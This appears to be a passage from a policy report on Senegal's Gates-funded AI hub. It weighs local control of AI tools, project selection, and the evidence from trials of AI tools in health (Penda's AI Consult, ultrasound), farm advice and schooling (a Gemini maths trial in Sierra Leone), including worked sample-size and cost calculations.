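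Tools designed in Senegal can still depend on a foreign supplier. Tech Care For All and Diallo both planned to build on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could raise the price or withdraw the model. In an editorial in Socialnetlink's magazine, Ismaïla Camara recommended open-source software to save on licence fees. Developers who download an open model would also avoid relying on a single supplier, but they would need computers to run it. Daouda Tandiang Djiba, president of AI Hub Sénégal, which is separate from the Scaling Hub, said in October 2026 that a shortage of computing power for training models was slowing Senegal's developers (allAfrica).

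The hub would serve Senegal better by requiring local control of AI tools than by requiring that they be made in Senegal. It could insist that an organisation in Senegal is able to run, repair and change each tool, and that the state can move its data if the supplier fails. It could accept foreign tools on those terms and pay local start-ups to adapt them. If a Senegalese tool is backed by comparable evidence, the hub should prefer it.

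Some Senegalese companies are already well funded. Kera Health, which Moustapha Cissé and two partners founded in 2023, runs a platform that combines medical records, laboratory results, prescriptions and insurance data. In June 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, approved investing up to about $10 million in Kera, according to allAfrica. That is close to the announced value of Senegal's whole agreement with the Gates Foundation, so Kera probably needs access to public clinics more than money from the hub. Cissé also sits on the national digital council, so reviewers from outside the council should assess any proposal from Kera.

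### How many tools, and who proposes them

If Senegal's hub receives a grant like Nigeria's, it will have about $130,000 a month. An equal split among five projects would give each $26,000 a month, before the hub paid its own staff. Putting all the money into one large service would give that service a better chance of succeeding, but if it failed, the hub would have no successful project.

If each candidate has a 17% chance of passing all five checks, as calculated earlier, the chance that at least one passes is about 60% with five candidates and almost 90% with twelve. These figures are somewhat optimistic because failures will tend to cluster, since a ministry that is slow to decide on one tool will be slow with the next. They still favour screening about a dozen tools cheaply and then backing one or two properly, ideally in different ministries.

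The hub could find its dozen tools through an open call. Such calls bring in ideas quickly. BusinessDay reported that the 2023 Grand Challenges call drew more than 1,300 proposals within two weeks, and about 50 of them won grants. The weakness is that applicants choose the problem, and many finish a prototype before they have anyone to use it.

Two recent competitions in Dakar had this difficulty. In October 2026 the Kiriku Voice challenge selected 15 teams from 74 applications to build voice tools in national languages. The three winners' prizes total just over CFA2 million (about $3,500), plus a month or two of support. At the closing event Djiba was still asking companies and public institutions to help the teams test their prototypes in real conditions, allAfrica reported. On 4 December Tontouma Bot, an assistant that guides people through administrative procedures in local languages,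 won a competition run by the telecoms company Orange. Its designer, Aïcha Ndiaye, says that it already works and that she is talking to potential partners (Nzanguila Ba, 2026, *Orange Summer Challenge 2026*).

A tool requested by a ministry has an owner from the start. But officials may ask for whatever will look impressive, or write the request around a supplier they already know. They may also know little about what AI can do. For this reason, Sen Hub IA, a programme supported by the French embassy, tries to raise awareness among public decision-makers, the embassy's cooperation attaché told Socialnetlink.

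Senegal could combine the two methods. The health ministry would describe a problem, estimate what it costs and name the official who would adopt a solution. The hub would then invite anyone to propose a solution, with or without AI. It could limit the call to tools that have completed a pilot, in line with the Nigerian hub's preference for mature tools.

### Taking Kajou's chatbot through the checks

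Kajou's chatbot is a good worked example because its plan is fairly specific, but it only partly passes the first check. It addresses a real problem, since people in rural Senegal often live far from a doctor and may not know which services are available nearby. However, "access to health information" is too broad for the hub to put a cost on. A narrower aim, such as getting pregnant women with danger signs to a clinic sooner, would give the health ministry something to count.

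It is less clear that AI is the right remedy. Kajou could fill a memory card with recorded advice in Wolof without using any AI. A chatbot improves on this if people can ask about their own situation and get a useful answer. According to the Gates Foundation, the database of health information would be available both online, over slow and brief connections, and offline, on the cards. It is unclear whether someone without a connection could ask the language model a new question or only look through stored answers. This matters because the cards are for people without a connection. If they get only stored answers, experts could check every one in advance, but the card would then be more like an audio reference book than a chatbot.

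The tool fails the evidence test for now. Kajou planned to have experts judge the answers and to survey the people who received the 1,000 cards. If all of them replied and were typical of rural users, the survey could measure satisfaction to within about three percentage points, but it could not show whether anyone's health improved. The experts would need to review many answers. If they checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million.

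The chatbot has no apparent owner in government. The grant description names Kajou and its project leader but no ministry or public health service. The chatbot is supposed to tell people about available services, so somebody has to keep a list of which health posts are open and what they offer. Only the health ministry can realistically do that for the whole country.

The route to users is the strongest part of the plan, because Kajou designed the service for poor connections from the start. Some facts are still missing, including how many rural phones take a memory card and who would hand the cards out. Cards also go out of date when medical advice changes. Replacing 1,000 is easy, but if each card cost $5 to buy, load and deliver, replacing a million would cost $5 million, more than the Nigerian hub's entire grant.

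The chatbot is therefore not ready for national use, though it may be worth reconsidering. Before paying for a trial, the hub should ask Kajou for the results of the 1,000-card pilot and ask the health ministry whether it wants the service.

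## Testing whether a health tool improves care

Kajou's chatbot failed the evidence check, and most of Senegal's other candidates probably would too. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI health tool in Senegal. The strongest evidence from African primary care comes from Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Vyonne Njeri described its AI Consult tool at the Dakar gathering.

A health tool normally goes through four stages of testing. Developers first compare the tool's answers on stored cases with those of experts. They then run it alongside clinicians, who do not see its advice. In a supervised pilot, a few clinicians use the tool with real patients while someone watches for harm. The last stage is a randomised trial, which assigns the tool by chance so that a difference in patients' health can be attributed to it. Costs and risks rise at each stage, so dropping a weak tool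 early saves money and limits harm.

### Written questions from health workers

In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions based on the patients they typically see. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to these questions from five language models and from Rwandan doctors and nurses. Experts rated the answers to about 500 questions on 11 measures, each scored from 1 to 5. The best model, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49 and beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, while a doctor's cost $5.43.

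The doctors scored worst for leaving out important information, and the experts seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers. Extra detail helps if the health worker can use it, but one treating a feverish child may need only two lines. Before the test, nurses had removed 1,534 of the 7,143 questions because they were inaudible or lacked necessary details. A live service would still receive such questions, and the test can't show how the models would handle them.

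Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, tested how health workers perform when they use a model, which is closer to real practice. In Lagos, 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answered 15 questions from women, first alone and then with ChatGPT-3.5, giving 1,080 answers in total. A panel of clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on all six measures, including accuracy and safety, and community health workers gained most. But some of the improvement may come from having a second try at the same questions. The researchers collected the answers in March 2024, and current models are much better than ChatGPT-3.5.

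Tests like these can rule out a bad tool for very little money. They can't show whether a busy health worker would ask a clear question or follow the answer, or whether the patient would recover.

### Silent running and supervised pilots

AI Consult has a silent setting, in which it reads a clinician's notes and records the alerts it would have given. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) used this setting for clinicians in the comparison group of *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. One of those clinicians saw a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who later died. The tool had recorded several red alerts that the patient's heart and lungs needed a closer check.

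Silent running, in which the tool's alerts are hidden from the clinician, can show how the tool performs on real, incomplete notes and which mistakes it might have caught. It can't show whether the clinician would have acted on the alerts. It also creates an ethical problem, because a hidden alert could save a life if someone read it in time. The hub should decide in advance who will read these alerts and how quickly.

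*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test planned for community health workers in two Rwandan districts, using audio recordings of their consultations. The models would have to work from what people actually said rather than from tidy questions like those in the earlier Rwandan study.

A supervised pilot in Kenya covered 532 newborns between September 2024 and June 2025, 452 of them at one hospital, according to *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. A pilot like this can show whether staff manage to use a tool and what problems are common, but it can easily miss rare harms. If a tool seriously harmed one baby in 1,000, there would be about a 59% chance of no such case among 532.

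### The first large study of AI Consult

The version of AI Consult that Korom and colleagues studied runs inside Penda's electronic patient records and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool checks it. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

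The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 Nairobi clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, a gap too small to affect the results.

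To measure errors, 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, after a month to get used to it, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits.

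Patients' reports were less clear. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than 40% of them. Among those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped with the analysis and selected the reviewing doctors. The authors all worked for OpenAI, Penda or Nairobi County. Random assignment and blind review limit how much these interests could bias the result, but findings from an outside team would be more trustworthy.

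#### What changed after coaching

At first, many clinicians paid little attention to the tool. Penda found that 35–40% of visits in both groups initially ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts.

In March Penda began active coaching. A respected colleague in each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers explained why it mattered. Penda also sent clinicians their own rate of unresolved alerts and their ranking among peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

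The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, but 12.7% from March onwards. Coaching probably caused much of this improvement, but Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Coaching also did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

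### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a trial designed to measure patients' health began at all 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported case, and a third decided if they could not agree.

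Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear effect on patients.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported it simply as a 23% decrease in treatment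 failures, which readers could easily take for the raw result.

The table compares the two studies.

| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Clinicians' work | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better treatment plan 71% higher |
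| Patients, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure within 14 days |

Both studies found that the work documented was better with the tool, but neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the first study, the median visit was over three minutes longer with the tool, while in the trial it was 11 minutes in both groups.

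The trial also had a new funder, the Gates Foundation, and was sponsored by PATH, a global health non-profit. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The Gates Foundation has an interest in good news about AI, so it is reassuring that the trial reported no clear benefit to patients.

The trial may have underestimated the tool's effect. All of Penda's clinicians could use an earlier version in 2024, and some in the comparison group may have used the newer one only days before the trial began. If clinicians in the comparison group had learned from the tool, they would have kept some of the benefit after losing access.

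Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because the model cost only 4 cents per patient. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. If the best estimate is right, the model's fees come to about $8 for each failure avoided, not counting software, training and support.

### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

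Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, noted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. For example, prescribing a needless antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold will still clear up.

The first study's figures, for example, imply that the reviewing doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of the patients Penda reached said they were not feeling better. Most of these errors can't have made much difference within a week, though some could do harm later, such as by increasing antibiotic resistance.

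Some of the errors may also have been gaps in the notes. The reviewers saw only the records, so a clinician who listened to a child's chest but didn't note it would look careless. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. The reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two doctors judging the same visit for treatment errors scored 0.22.

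Patients' reactions are not always a good measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), evidently because some wanted the inappropriate medicine.

Some benefits take years to appear. A clinician who spots high blood pressure today may prevent a stroke ten years from now, which a 14-day follow-up can't detect.

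#### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that treatment fails for 4% of patients without a tool and 3.5% with it, similar to the gap in Penda's phone calls. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting the effect if it is real. The first bracket squared is 7.84, the second is 0.0384 + 0.0338 = 0.0722, and the difference squared is 0.000025. The trial therefore needs about 22,600 patients in each group, or three times as many as Penda reached by phone.

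That assumes patients' results are independent. But patients who see the same clinician or visit the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. To correct for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their results are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a multiplier of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.006.

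With the same multiplier, and 10% of patients lost to follow-up, our example needs about 75,000 patients and nearly 840 clinicians. Penda has a little over 100 clinicians. Asking 100 clinicians to enrol 750 patients each would not be enough, because the multiplier would then rise above 5.

The trial could reliably detect a drop in treatment failure only if the rate at least halved, from 2% to 1%. Few tools that offer advice could have an effect that large. Co-author Bilal Mateen of PATH told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

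### Ignored alerts and over-reliance

Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the earlier version of AI Consult. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is risky because a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis sees no reason to ask for help. Penda therefore made the next version run automatically.

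Even with automatic alerts, clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. In the randomised trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

Patients can be seriously harmed when clinicians don't act on an alert. In the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Alerts did not always display properly at that time, so the clinician may not have seen these recommendations.

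The opposite danger is that clinicians follow bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using the button version. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%). Clinicians acted on this advice in 67 of those cases (58%), but acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient. The team found no patient harmed as a result.

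Part of what looks like clear over-reliance may come from how the reviewers counted. In most of the cases they called major safety concerns, the model had failed to flag a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then kept to the original plan could count as having followed harmful advice. The tool's false reassurance in those cases is a real fault, but it did not lead anyone to abandon a correct decision.

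Over-reliance may be a greater danger among people with less training. In the Lagos study, most of the community health workers said they never disagreed with ChatGPT, while doctors and nurses sometimes did. Users need some experience to recognize which advice is useful. Njeri, for example, told Michigan Public that AI Consult's advice is seldom wrong and that she finds it helpful about half the time.

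It is unclear whether such tools weaken clinicians' skills over time. In the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests they were learning from the tool. Researchers could test this in a longer study by switching the tool off for a month and checking whether the improvement lasts.

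### AI ultrasound for dating pregnancies

A health worker who knows how far along a pregnancy is can tell whether labour has started too early and whether a baby is growing normally. The World Health Organization recommends a scan before 24 weeks, as *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology* notes, but many clinics have nobody trained to do one. With AI-assisted ultrasound, a nurse or midwife moves a handheld probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern, called a blind sweep, and the software estimates the age of the pregnancy, so the user does not have to interpret an image.

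AI ultrasound tools have estimated gestational age accurately in tests. In a 2024 study of 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill in the United States, beginners using an AI device between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy were wrong by an average of 3.2 days, against 3.0 days for specialists with standard machines, according to AONL's *AI tool accurately estimates gestational age*. An October 2025 presentation by the Gates Foundation, which funds such devices, gives an average error of 3.88 days across all stages of pregnancy. A Google model also did as well as standard assessments at sites in Chicago and Nairobi, according to AuntMinnie's *Ultrasound MinnieCast, Episode 12*.

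Ultrasound dating is easier to test than general medical advice because researchers can compare each estimate with a reliable early scan. But an accurate date helps only if someone acts on it, for example by sending a woman in early labour to a hospital that can care for a premature baby. Two studies announced in September 2026 should bring the evidence closer to everyday care. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* (Deen, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) will measure accuracy in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) will examine how to introduce the technology in Zambia. Neither has reported results yet.

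The closest Senegalese study is a trial of the echOpen handheld probe. FindATrial's *Using a handheld ultrasound device for pregnancy follow-up in Senegal* describes a plan to enrol 224 women and compare the probe, used by midwives, with regular ultrasound. It doesn't mention AI. One of the two sites is the health post in Karang, so the study could show how well such a device works in an ordinary Senegalese post. However, Syfrah, another trial directory, lists the study as open only to women at least 37 weeks pregnant, which is too late to test how well the probe dates early pregnancies.

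### From Nairobi to a Senegalese health post

Penda's clinics are unusually well suited to a tool like AI Consult. They have electronic records, on-site laboratories and pharmacies, and a team that regularly reviews the quality of care. Before Penda used language models, it had already used simpler software and other improvements to raise its clinicians' compliance with treatment guidelines from the national level of about 40% to over 90%.

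A Senegalese health post is usually a small public facility run by a nurse. The country had 1,584 of them in 2022, and one nurse or nursing assistant for every 2,937 people, according to *Factors associated with Senegalese health workers’ willingness to receive mobile digital payments*. In 2019, 14.5% of rural households had internet access. That share has probably risen since, and a post may have a better connection than the homes around it, but a tool that needs to respond within seconds would still work poorly in many places.

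The tool could help more in Senegal than at Penda. A nurse working alone has nobody to consult, and where the standard of care is lower, there are more mistakes to catch. Agweyu and colleagues suggest the tool might achieve more in clinics that are less well equipped than Penda's.

There are also good reasons to expect a smaller benefit in Senegal. AI Consult checks only what someone types into an electronic record, so a health post that keeps paper registers would have to change how it works before it could use the tool. A correct recommendation to test a child's blood doesn't help if the post has no test. The coaching may be the hardest part to copy, because it relied on managers who could see every alert and had time to talk to the clinicians. Without that support, results in Senegal may look more like Penda's first month, when clinicians left most red alerts unresolved.

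The quality of the advice is the result most likely to carry over to Senegal, once developers have adapted the tool to French and to the country's treatment guidelines. The reduction in errors is less certain to carry over, and the tool has not yet been proven to benefit patients.

The hub should therefore repeat the early stages in Senegal, which are fairly cheap. It could start with a few hundred cases from health posts, then run the tool silently in posts that already have electronic records, and then run a supervised pilot. If each post enrolled 90 patients, a trial on the scale of our example would need nearly 840 posts, more than half of those in the country.

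A smaller trial could instead measure how often nurses treat patients correctly. Researchers could send trained actors with the same symptoms to different posts, so that they don't have to judge care from the notes alone. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 visits in each group before allowing for clustering. If the results were good and the health ministry decided to expand the tool's use, it could choose at random which posts received it first and compare them with those still waiting. The roll-out would also test whether patients benefit, for much less money than a separate trial of that size.

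## Testing tools for farmers and schools

Farm and school tools should be easier to judge than a tool for nurses, because researchers can weigh a harvest or mark a maths test, while most of a nurse's patients would recover without the tool. But farm trials are slow because most Senegalese farmers get one rainy season a year, and a trial that misses the sowing has to wait for the next one. People also tend to stop using new tools after a few weeks.

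### How a spoken question becomes advice

The Gates Foundation paid for five trial AI advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a service would handle a call from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, where the rains are late. She asks in Swahili when to plant. Software turns her speech into text and translates it into English. A second program identifies the question as being about beans and dependent on the weather, then fetches a forecast. A language model finds planting advice in a library of farming documents, combines it with the forecast and writes an answer. Other software translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud. She hears it five to eight seconds later.

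The library gives agronomists some control over the advice, but they have to collect the documents, check them and keep them up to date. Early mistakes also carry through to the advice. If the software mishears the name of a pest, the farmer may get sound advice for a different pest. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, likewise count accurate speech recognition and farmers' own terms among the keys to building a voice adviser in India.

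A service can also send advice without being asked. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot linked to field sensors. It sent one cotton grower a message saying that soil moisture had fallen to 30%, no rain was likely for five days, and the field needed water by the next evening. Most Senegalese farmers depend on rain, so advice on when to sow or apply fertiliser would be more useful to them.

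### When a weather forecast is worth following

Conventional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn from decades of weather records how conditions tend to develop. Once trained, they can produce a forecast in minutes with far less computing power, which makes frequent local forecasts more affordable. The forecasts can still be wrong for a particular village, and even an accurate one is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision.

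Suppose a groundnut farmer has just had the first good rain. If she sows now and a long dry spell follows, her seedlings die and resowing costs her CFA60,000 (about $106) in seed and labour. If she waits a week, the shorter season costs her CFA15,000 of harvest. Waiting pays only if the chance of a long dry spell is above 25% (15,000 ÷ 60,000).

If a dry spell normally follows the first rain 10% of the time and a warning means the chance is 20%, the forecast is informative, but the farmer should still sow. If a warning means a 50% chance, waiting saves her CFA15,000 on average. The hub could cheaply test how reliable the warnings are before sending any, by running a model on past seasons and comparing its warnings with rainfall records from Senegalese villages.

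### Whether farmers act on the advice

A farm tool works only if its advice is right, farmers follow it, and their yield or income then rises. Most of the evidence on AI chatbots so far is about whether farmers follow the advice.

Collis and colleagues report that the research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used the services in Kenya and Bihar. It asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the service, then subtracted the percentage who answered 6 or less from the percentage who answered 9 or 10. The average score was 60, above the company's benchmarks for digital farm services of 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

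A third of the surveyed farmers found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to have trouble. Among those who had not applied the advice, half said they lacked the money or could not get the inputs, problems that better software would not have solved. The survey probably overstates how well the services work for ordinary smallholders, because 30% of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among smallholders generally.

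Farmers may trust advice more if a person has checked it. In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 farmers about a system in which a government farm adviser reviews the AI's draft before it goes out. They strongly agreed that this review increased their trust. The opinions of 36 people are too little evidence for the study's conclusion that fully automated advice lacks credibility. Review is also hard to provide where advisers are scarce, as in Kenya, which has fewer than one for every 1,000 farmers.

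It is also unclear how long farmers keep using a chatbot. The *Kissan-Dost* team gave participants a screen of sensor readings for 15 days, then the chatbot for another 15. Most had stopped looking at the screen by the second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. This is encouraging, but a new tool is most interesting in its first two weeks, and a groundnut crop takes three or four months to grow.

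High usage doesn't prove that AI crop advice works either. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that an Indian government chatbot has resolved more than 8.2 million queries, but these were about subsidy payments rather than crops.

### What happens to the harvest

Digital farm advice is older than chatbots. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* reports that over 15 randomised trials in eight countries have tested services such as text messages in Kenya and Rwanda and training videos in Ethiopia. On average, these services raise yields slightly.

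The Indian state of Odisha provides the best evidence that a government can run a service like this on a large scale. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomised the order in which 13,675 rice farmers in five districts received Ama Krushi, a free voice service that reaches millions of farmers in the state. In the survey data, farmers with access knew more, adopted more of the recommended practices and had modestly higher yields. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, the non-profit that built the service with the state government, so an outside evaluation would be useful. Ama Krushi was also not a chatbot like those developers now offer.

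A chatbot's main advantage over a recorded message should be that it can fit its advice to one farmer's field. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer's *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (2024) compared generic crop advice with advice tailored to pictures of each farmer's crop in India and Kenya, and found that tailoring did not significantly improve results. A chatbot could still do better than a recording because it also lets farmers ask follow-up questions. But the hub should compare any farm chatbot with good recorded messages in Wolof, which cost much less, and not just with no advice.

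Three randomised trials should soon provide better evidence on AI advice:

- In Kenya, Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of the Farmer.Chat chatbot with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages. Half the villages get the app. The trial covers two seasons and ends in March 2027.
- In northern Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages and will measure fertiliser use, yield and profit. It began in June 2026. All the farmers can use the AI tool, so the trial seems to compare ways of presenting the advice.
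- In Ethiopia, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) runs from May 2026 to January 2028.

The Nigerian trial may tell Senegal most, since farmers in northern Nigeria also depend on one short rainy season.

Even these trials could miss a small gain. Suppose that yields vary between farms with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of half the average yield. To detect a 3% difference with the same power as in the health example, a trial would need 7.84 × 2 × 0.5² ÷ 0.03², or about 4,400 farmers in each group. That is a fifth of the number of patients in the health example, but nearly three times the number of farmers in each half of the Kenyan trial. On the same assumptions, the smallest gain the Kenyan trial could reliably detect is about 5%. For Odisha's trial, it is about 2.4% if half the farmers had the service. Both figures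 would be higher if the calculation allowed for neighbours having similar harvests, although data from before the trial can offset some of the increase.

The hub launched after the 2026 crops were planted, so its first full season will be 2027, with harvest data at the end of that year. Results from a single season may also be misleading, because advice that helps in a dry year may make no difference in a wet one.

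### What 3% more groundnuts is worth

Groundnuts are one of Senegal's main cash crops. Suppose a household grows two hectares, harvests 1,000 kg from each and sells at CFA300 per kilogram, close to the official price in recent seasons. Following the advice raises its yields by 3% but costs CFA6,000 in extra fertiliser and labour. One in four registered households follows the advice.

| Step | Amount per season |
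|---|---|
| Normal harvest (2,000 kg at CFA300) | CFA600,000 (about $1,060) |
| 3% more yield (60 kg) | CFA18,000 |
| Extra fertiliser and labour | CFA6,000 |
| Net gain for a household that follows the advice | CFA12,000 (about $21) |
| Average net gain per registered household | CFA3,000 (about $5) |

The service loses money for the country if it costs more than CFA3,000 per registered household. If a human adviser who checks difficult answers costs CFA1.2 million a season and covers 1,000 households, that adds CFA1,200 per household. With another CFA1,000 for calls and computing, the total is CFA2,200, which leaves a gain of CFA800 per household. Across 100,000 households, the gain is CFA80 million a season, or about $140,000.

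If half of the households following the advice stop in the second season, the average gain drops to CFA1,500. The cost of calls and computing falls to CFA500, but the adviser still costs CFA1,200 however many households follow the advice, so the service loses CFA200 per household. With these figures, the service stops paying for itself once use has fallen by 40%.

The one-in-four step applies only if the 3% is the gain among households that follow the advice. Trials like Odisha's usually report the average gain for everyone offered the service, which already includes those who ignored it.

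A farmer is also unlikely to notice an extra 60 kg in a harvest that can rise or fall by several hundred kilograms with the rain, so it is hard for her to tell whether the advice is working. This may be one reason people give up on services that do help.

### Whether schools are in the hub's remit

Education does not appear to be part of the Dakar hub's work for now. The 2025 agreement named only health and agriculture. Ba wrote that those two were "among" the hub's sectors at the launch, so the hub may include others, but Ba didn't name education. The Rwandan and Nigerian hubs both cover education.

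In November 2025 the foundation committed $4,998,331 over 37 months to a group in Dakar to build political support for basic learning in sub-Saharan Africa (Gates Foundation's *Speak Up Africa Senegal* (2026)). The grant's stated purpose does not mention AI or the hub.

Senegal is also trying AI in schools, with no visible link to the hub. allAfrica's *Allo Goor Gi, une IA avec des contenues pédagogiques certifiés* (2026) describes Allo Goor Gi, an assistant that Alioune Badara Mbengue presented in July 2026. The assistant answers pupils' questions and helps teachers, using lessons that teachers wrote and inspectors approved. That approval is a reason to trust the content, but it would take a trial to show whether pupils learn more.

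### The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone

The most relevant school trial took place in Sierra Leone, also in West Africa, between October and December 2025. Google ran it with Fab AI, an education organisation. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools.

The researchers randomly assigned half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini app that asks pupils questions instead of simply giving answers. Teachers were to use it in two of the four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, 12 hours in all. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups had received the same one-day training.

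An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because pupils in those countries usually learn little in a year.

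#### Which pupils gained

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, so the tool widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. Those who started one standard deviation above the average gained an estimated 0.45 standard deviations, compared with only 0.06 for those who started one standard deviation below it. Poor reading did not clearly reduce the benefit, which is surprising for a tool that works through written English.

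The results also differed by grade. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08). Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, too few to conclude that the tool harms younger pupils, but the average shouldn't be applied to every grade.

#### How far to trust the result

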